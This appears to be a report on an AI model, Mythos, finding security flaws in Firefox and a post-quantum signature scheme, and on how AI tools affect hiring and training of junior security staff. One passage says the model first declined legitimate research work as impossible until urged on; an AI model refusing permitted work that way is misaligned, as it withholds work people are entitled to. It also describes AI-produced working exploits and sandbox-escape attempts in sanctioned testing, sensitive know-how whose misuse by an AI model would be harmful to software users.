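Mozilla used Mythos to find security flaws in its own browser, Firefox. In a single release, Firefox 150, it fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, and it rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker would usually have to combine several such flaws to take over the browser. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and Mozilla found some of the rest with other models or older methods.

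In July Anthropic announced that Mythos had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a mathematical method for checking that a message is genuine). HAWK's designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength, in about 60 hours and for about $100,000. For the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work to break a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break and nobody had deployed HAWK, but PostQuantum.com reported that the designers withdrew it the next day.

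The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography that HAWK uses. Most of the researcher's advice to the model was about managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

### Finding flaws and dealing with them

A company can now buy computing time to get much of the ability to find unknown flaws that RAND wanted in a level 4 security team. This reduces the value of one of the skills that fellowships are best placed to teach. In its guide written after the Mythos announcement, 80,000 Hours considers the shortage of people most acute in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, which includes checking whether AI developers are keeping to an agreement. It still values people who can test defences by attacking them.

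After Mythos found the flaws, Mozilla's staff had to remove duplicates, decide what was urgent, write and test repairs, and get them to users. More than 100 people contributed code. Staff also chose which parts of the browser to search, with some help from automated signals. They found they could easily switch to a better model, but the process around it had to suit Firefox's code and working habits. A newcomer would have needed time to learn both.

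One of Firefox's best protections came from an earlier redesign. Security researchers had reported several ways for an attacker to break out of the compartment where the browser runs a website's code. Mozilla changed the design so that the whole approach stopped working, rather than repairing each flaw separately. When its staff later read the models' logs, they saw many attempts to escape by this route, all of which had failed. To make such a change, an engineer has to recognise what several reports have in common and judge whether the new design will break anything users need.

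People also decide what most needs protecting. A model can help with the smaller choices. For example, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos rank the files in each program by how likely they were to contain flaws. But even if a model assessed the risks perfectly, managers would still have to decide how much speed to give up for security.

Deciding whom to trust can be just as difficult. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a limited group of partners through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had an exceptionally good tool for finding flaws in software, but it still failed to keep out an unauthorised group that got in through a contractor.

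Models may take over some of the work of handling incidents. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks to become more frequent, and think most response teams will be unable to hire enough people to keep up. They advise using models to sort alerts, follow leads during an investigation and draft the first account of what went wrong, so that people can concentrate on the cases that need their attention. This would automate much of a junior analyst's job, but somebody would still have to decide whether to take a service offline, and answer for the decision.

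### Beginners and experts with the same model

Some evidence already suggests that a strong model can make up for a lack of training. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos to look overnight for a flaw that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and by morning they had a complete, working attack. The HAWK researcher also achieved something specialists had not. These abilities are likely to spread. Cisco cites an estimate that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best ones.

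But Anthropic's engineers are not typical beginners, since they work at a leading AI company and have colleagues who know security well. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how many such attempts failed.

It also helped that these results were easy to check. An attack on a program either works or it doesn't, and the HAWK researcher could run the attack from start to finish. Mythos's other main result in cryptography was much harder to check. It found a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. The attack needs far too much data to carry out, so people had to check the reasoning. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. They were not cryptography experts and had to learn much of the subject as they went, so an expert would probably have been quicker.

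Inexperience may have helped at an earlier stage, though. Mythos at first declined to work on the problem because it considered an improvement impossible. The researcher repeatedly urged it to look for something new, where an expert might have agreed with the model and stopped.

A defender often can't quickly check whether a model is right. If the model wrongly dismisses an alert, nothing crashes, and the company may not discover the mistake until the intruder has stolen the weights. Ian Molloy, who leads security research at IBM, warned in the Cisco report that people without expertise may keep approving what an AI agent recommends.

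Employers and funders interviewed by MATS in late 2025 similarly reported that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Senior engineers noticed when a model had designed a program badly and told it what to change, while junior engineers often accepted code that someone then had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. These are impressions about software engineering and research rather than security, and newer models may need less correction. Still, the same problem arises in security whenever a model's work looks plausible to someone who doesn't know the system.

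Security professionals say they now spend more time on this kind of judgement. ISC2 (2026), which awards the CISSP, surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Of these, 65 percent were spending more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust its recommendations, and 62 percent did not think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills. About a quarter said their employers often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it. The 62 percent is weaker evidence than the answers about time spent, because ISC2 makes money from certifying skills and experienced people like to think that theirs still matter.

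A beginner probably gains most from a strong model when looking for flaws in a program they can test. Experienced people have the advantage when the model's answer is hard to check or depends on how a particular organisation works, as is often the case when defending a frontier company. Beginners may also learn faster with a model's help. Cisco cites an experiment on writing in which people who practised with AI made less effort but did better afterwards without it. That is encouraging for fellowships, although writing is very different from handling an intrusion.

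### Skills needs and junior job adverts

Security teams were reporting a growing shortage of skills before Mythos. ISC2 surveyed more than 16,000 people in July and August 2025 for *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025). Fifty-nine percent of respondents said their teams had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44 percent in 2024. Respondents most often said their teams needed skills in AI (41 percent), followed by cloud security (36 percent). They blamed tight budgets about as often as a lack of suitable people.

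Cicero's *Efficiency Today, Vulnerability Tomorrow* uses the 59 percent figure to argue that AI is eliminating the junior jobs that produce experts. The figure alone does not show this, because it measures what teams lack, not how many juniors they hire. In ISC2's May 2026 survey, which is more relevant, 56 percent of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, and only 12 percent said AI had increased it. But 53 percent also thought AI was creating new kinds of entry-level jobs.

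The training company SANS surveyed 947 security leaders and recruiters for a report it released in March 2026. Among organisations where AI had changed people's roles, 32 percent had reduced analyst roles and 22 percent had reduced incident responder roles. People may not have lost their jobs, since the reductions could include hiring freezes (SC Media, 2026). Only 16 percent of organisations had cut staff numbers because of AI, according to SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026). Employers found people with at least 15 years' experience the hardest to hire, while only 4 percent found entry-level posts the hardest to fill.

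Adverts for security analysts fell about as much as adverts for all security jobs between 2022 and 2024. Saurabh (2026), in *The Bench You'll Need in Three Years*, wrote that analyst adverts fell by about 25 percent over that period, and linked the shrinking supply of trained people to AI tools. The figure comes from the recruitment firm CyberSN, which counted 45,496 analyst adverts in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Which Top Cybersecurity Role of 2024 Was Featured in 64,000+ Job Postings?*. CyberSN's total for all security jobs also fell by about 25 percent, dropping 22 percent in 2023 and another 4 percent in 2024 (Axios, 2025).

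Most of the overall fall had happened by 2023, long before any model could do what Mythos does. CyberSN attributed the decline in analyst jobs partly to AI and partly to companies outsourcing their security, according to SC Media. The years are also hard to compare because CyberSN shortened its counting period from 45 days to 30 in July 2023, according to its *US Cybersecurity Job Posting Data Report* (2024).

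More recent adverts suggest that employers prefer senior people, but not that junior hiring has collapsed. Cisco's report uses data from the job site Indeed for the G7 countries. Between October 2025 and March 2026, adverts with a senior job title rose 65 percent from the same months a year earlier, while those with a junior title rose 5.9 percent. Only 0.7 percent of adverts had a junior title, so job titles are a poor measure of how many beginners employers hired. The data also end just before the Mythos announcement.

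### How fewer juniors now could mean fewer experts later

If a model sorts the alerts, employers save money, but beginners lose the practice through which many analysts develop judgement. Cisco's report calls this work "the layer where judgment was learned".

A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the supply of experts. Suppose employers hire 1,000 junior analysts a year, and after eight years 50 of them have become the kind of expert a frontier company wants. If employers halve their junior hiring in 2027, the supply of new experts stays at 50 a year until 2035 and then falls to 25. Even if they reverse the cut as soon as they notice the drop, the supply takes another eight years to recover.

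An individual employer has little reason to prevent this. It saves a junior's salary immediately and can hope to hire experts whom someone else trained. Saurabh, who runs a security company, recommends that even small teams keep at least one supervised junior post and fund it with some of what they save through AI. The problem also predates Mythos. In ISC2's 2024 survey, more than 30 percent of respondents said their teams had no entry-level staff, according to ASIS International.

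There are other ways to become an expert. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 56 percent of respondents had come into security from IT jobs, so many had learned how real systems work before they sorted security alerts. New juniors could also learn by checking the work of AI agents, if someone teaches them enough to notice mistakes. Cisco's report recommends having juniors do some basic tasks by hand.

New cuts will not affect frontier companies for some time, because the experts they will want to hire in the next few years already work in security. By the mid-2030s, AI models may do much of the senior work too, given that Mythos could do things that Opus 4.6 almost never managed a few months earlier. If employers stop training juniors because they expect this, and they turn out to be wrong, they will have few ways to replace their experts quickly.
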